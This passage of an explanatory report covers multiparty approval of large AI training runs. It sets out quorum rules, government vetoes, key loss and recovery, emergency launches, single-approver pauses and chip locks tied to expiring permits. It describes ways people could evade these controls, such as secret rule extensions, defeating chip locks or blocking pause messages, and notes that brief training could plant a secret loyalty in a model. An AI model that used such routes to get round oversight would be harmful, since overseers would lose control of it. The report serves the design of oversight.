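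Governments could also have different numbers of votes. Suppose there are 100 votes and a decision needs 60. A state can block a decision alone only if it has at least 41 votes, so no more than two states can have a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise write rules against them (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc.

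An approver may veto a run for reasons that have little to do with safety. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries behind in AI could threaten a veto to make the leaders slow down or share technology, though they don't expect countries to use it regularly. A company whose run is refused to win a concession learns nothing about whether the run is dangerous. Ansari considers politics the main objection to any system that can disable chips remotely, because many states will not accept another country being able to switch off their computers. Proposals to divide this control among several governments exist only in outline.

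Governments might do better to inspect training runs than to vote on them. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model of a race between two powers. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If *U* is the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins, cooperation is stable when

```
U × (1 − d) × w < 1
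```

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 74%. If governments only verify each other's runs, the victim of cheating can respond at once, which keeps *w* near 50%. If locks in the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly defeats its own locks gains a larger lead while its rival's chips stay locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. The result is sensitive to *U*, which nobody can measure.

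The hardware isn't ready. In April 2026 Ansari rated the feasibility of multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four levels, because no prototype existed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on licensing AI hardware "currently nascent". Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

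Ansari also lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, how to choose the approvers, what to do when one of them doesn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add. A company can answer these questions for its own panel much sooner than governments can, because it controls its scheduler and appoints the approvers.

### Absence and refusal

Under the three-of-five rule, three refusals are enough to block a run, and so are three absences. If each approver is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are unreachable is

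```
10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²  +  5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9  +  0.1⁵  =  0.00856, or 0.86%
```

If all five had to sign, the chance of failure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 36 large runs a year, that rule would delay about 15 of them, compared with one every three years under the three-of-five rule.

A refusal, a lost key and an empty seat all reduce the number of people who might sign. The next table shows how quickly the margin disappears. It also covers rule changes, which need four signatures:

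| Approvers able and willing to sign | Chance of not getting three signatures | Chance of not getting four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 34% |
| 3 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

One signer who always refuses causes the laboratory little trouble, but if two refuse, every run needs the signatures of all three others. The laboratory should fill empty seats quickly, even though it can still start runs while seats are empty.

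One signature must come from outside the staff, so if the board member is the only outsider, nothing can start while that person is away. This raises the chance of failure from 0.86% to 10.3%. Another reason to appoint a second outsider is that replacing the cluster manager with an auditor lowers the chance to 1.6%.

In practice, absences are correlated, because staff take the same holidays and a network failure at head office could cut off all the approvers. A 1% chance of such a failure would raise the risk of getting too few votes under the three-of-five rule from 0.86% to 1.8%. Deputies help if they work somewhere else. If each approver has a deputy who is also unreachable 10% of the time, independently, the chance of missing three or more votes falls to about one in 100,000.

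The verifier should never count silence as approval. If it accepted any manifest that nobody had answered within a week, an attacker could start a run by keeping approvers offline or by submitting the manifest during a holiday. Silence should not count as refusal either, because a refusal gives the other approvers a reason to look more closely. An approver who objects should therefore sign a refusal that explains the objection, which the others can read before they vote.

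Checking three signatures takes a computer a fraction of a second, so almost all the delay comes from people. The laboratory can absorb most of it by sending out manifests two weeks before the planned start. The main remaining risk is that an approver is unreachable for the whole two weeks, and the chance of that should be well below 10%.

Permanent disagreement is harder to resolve. If two approvers object to every run on principle and a third is often away, the laboratory can rarely train anything large. Its board can replace approvers, but it should not replace them for refusing a particular run. Otherwise, approvers would learn that the board can get around a refusal by replacing whoever made it.

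### Extending old permission during a dispute

A deadlock can also stop work that the approvers have already permitted. Aarne and Petrie consider this problem for the rules that would govern AI chips. Under their basic design, all approvers must sign each new version of the rules, and each version expires after a period such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an old one. If the approvers can't agree on the next version, every chip locks when the current one expires, so one government could demand almost anything in return for its signature.

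They propose requiring fewer approvers to extend the existing rules than to change them. A majority, or even a single approver, could then keep the existing rules in force while negotiations continue.

This creates a new way to cheat. Suppose all the governments sign a stricter version, and one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old one. It can then run the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips have no means of finding out that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

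- **More signatures for an extension.** Secret extensions become harder, but hostage-taking becomes easier. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.
- **Proof of the version in use.** Chips could report which rules they have loaded and refuse to go back to older ones. A government could still claim to have lost some chips and move them to a secret site.
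- **Numbered signatures.** Each approver's key could sit in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. How to build this is still a matter for research.

The laboratory could use a limited form of the same idea. Suppose the permission for its 30-day run is about to expire while the approvers argue about an amendment. The laboratory could let two of them extend the permission once, by seven days, without changing the code, the data or the total of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The extra week would let the job use hours that three people had already approved. If extensions were unlimited or could add hours, two approvers could keep a run going that the other three no longer wanted.

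Extending the trust list needs more care, because the list may still contain a stolen key. A report of a lost or stolen key must therefore override any extension.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback in which chips always allow small-scale work, and perhaps the use of models already confirmed to be safe. The laboratory's cap on unapproved jobs similarly lets small experiments continue during a deadlock, which slightly reduces the pressure on approvers to give in.

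### Lost keys and departing approvers

When one key is lost, the other four approvers can replace it by signing a new trust list, but all four must sign. If a second key is lost before then, the laboratory can still start runs with the remaining three approvers, but it can no longer replace the lost keys itself. If each approver has a 5% chance of losing their key in a year, and no keys are replaced, the chance of at least two losses is 2.3%. Giving every approver a spare key, stored in a different place, reduces this to less than 0.01% if the losses are independent.

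The laboratory still needs a way to recover when spares fail. It could give recovery keys to three parties who hold no other vote, such as the chair of the board, a law firm and a second auditor. All three would have to sign for a new key, after checking in person who it belongs to. A 30-day delay would give a supposedly missing approver time to object.

Recovery must not become an easier way to take over the panel. If the three holders could replace any number of keys, they could appoint a quorum of their own. The verifier should therefore let them restore no more than two seats:

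| Keys lost | Approvers left | Seats to restore before four can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Once four approvers can sign, they can fill any other empty seat under the normal rule. Even if all three recovery holders were corrupt, they would control at most two votes, one short of a quorum. If four or five keys were lost at once, the board would have to install a new verifier and enrol everyone again, with outsiders watching.

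A departure is easier to handle because the laboratory usually knows the date in advance. The successor should enrol before the old approver leaves, and the new trust list should remove one key and add the other in a single step, so that the panel always has five members. The departing approver's signature can remain valid for runs already in progress, but runs that have not started should get a new signature from someone who will be there to answer for them.

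### Emergency launches

Few emergencies require a large training run. If a model in public use turns out to be dangerous, the laboratory can withdraw or restrict it without training anything. A rival's new release is a commercial problem rather than an emergency, and a quorum should resist the pressure it creates.

Withdrawing a faulty model may sometimes cause harm, for example because hospitals depend on it, while a short training run could repair the fault. In such cases, the laboratory might let two approvers start the run immediately, with a limit of 50,000 accelerator-hours, or five hours on the whole cluster. Even brief training can give a model a secret loyalty, so the repaired model should stay locked until a third approver has examined the run and signed.

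Approvers shouldn't prepare for emergencies by signing blank or general permissions, because a thief could use them, as happened at Drift. The laboratory could instead prepare the code and tests for a repair, and approvers could sign only when the repair is needed.

Every emergency launch should alert all five approvers and the full board. If the laboratory used the emergency procedure once a month, two signatures would in effect become its normal rule.

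### Why one approver might be enough to stop a run

Starting a run takes three signatures, but there is a good case for letting any one approver pause it. A mistaken pause only delays the run, since the job can save a checkpoint and continue later. But if the approvers must first agree to pause, a bad run may produce a dangerous model, which somebody could copy before the discussion ends.

OpenAI follows similar reasoning when monitoring models. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

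Requiring a quorum to stop a run would also be too slow. Suppose each of the five approvers has a 50% chance of responding within half an hour at night. The chance that at least one responds is 97%, but the chance that at least three do is only 50%.

The counterargument is that letting one signature stop a run makes sabotage easier, because a rival has to bribe only one approver and a thief has to steal only one key. If each of five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 23%, while the chance of losing at least three is 0.12%. An approver could also threaten to stop a run to win an unrelated argument. An attacker may not need a key, since forged evidence could lead an honest approver to pause a harmless run. Chepuri and Srivastava mention similar attacks on robots, in which false but plausible warnings keep the machine from moving.

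An approver who paused each of the laboratory's 36 large runs for one day would delay 8.64 million accelerator-hours of work, about 10% of what the cluster can do in a year. The loss would be smaller if other jobs used the machines during the pauses, as happened at OpenAI.

The laboratory can limit sabotage by making a pause easy to lift. If resuming takes three signatures, one hostile approver can delay a run but not end it, because the other four have a 5.2% chance of failing to produce three signatures. Requiring four, as the sample Securosys policy does for unblocking a key, would raise that chance to 34%. Pausing the same run again should require a second approver, because otherwise the first could stop it as soon as it resumed.

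It is safer for the board to review how each approver uses the power to pause runs than to limit each approver to a few pauses a year. With a limit, a dishonest manager could submit several harmless runs that looked suspicious, wait for the approvers to use up their pauses, and then start a harmful one.

With these limits, letting one approver pause a run is probably worth the risk inside a company, where the approvers know each other and can meet the same day. The case is weaker for a panel of governments, which might take weeks to lift a pause. A rival government that could pause a run alone would also have something close to a veto.

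A pause also has to reach the machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a chip's owner can block any signal telling the chip to stop, and that the only reliable way to switch it off remotely is to use a permission that expires unless renewed. The laboratory's verifier could give the training machines a six-hour permit and renew it automatically until an approver orders a pause. If an administrator then cut the connection to the verifier to keep the run going, the run would stop within six hours. The administrator might instead block the approver's message to the verifier, so the verifier should confirm every pause with a signed reply. An approver who gets no reply within a few minutes should telephone the data centre and ask staff to stop the job by hand.
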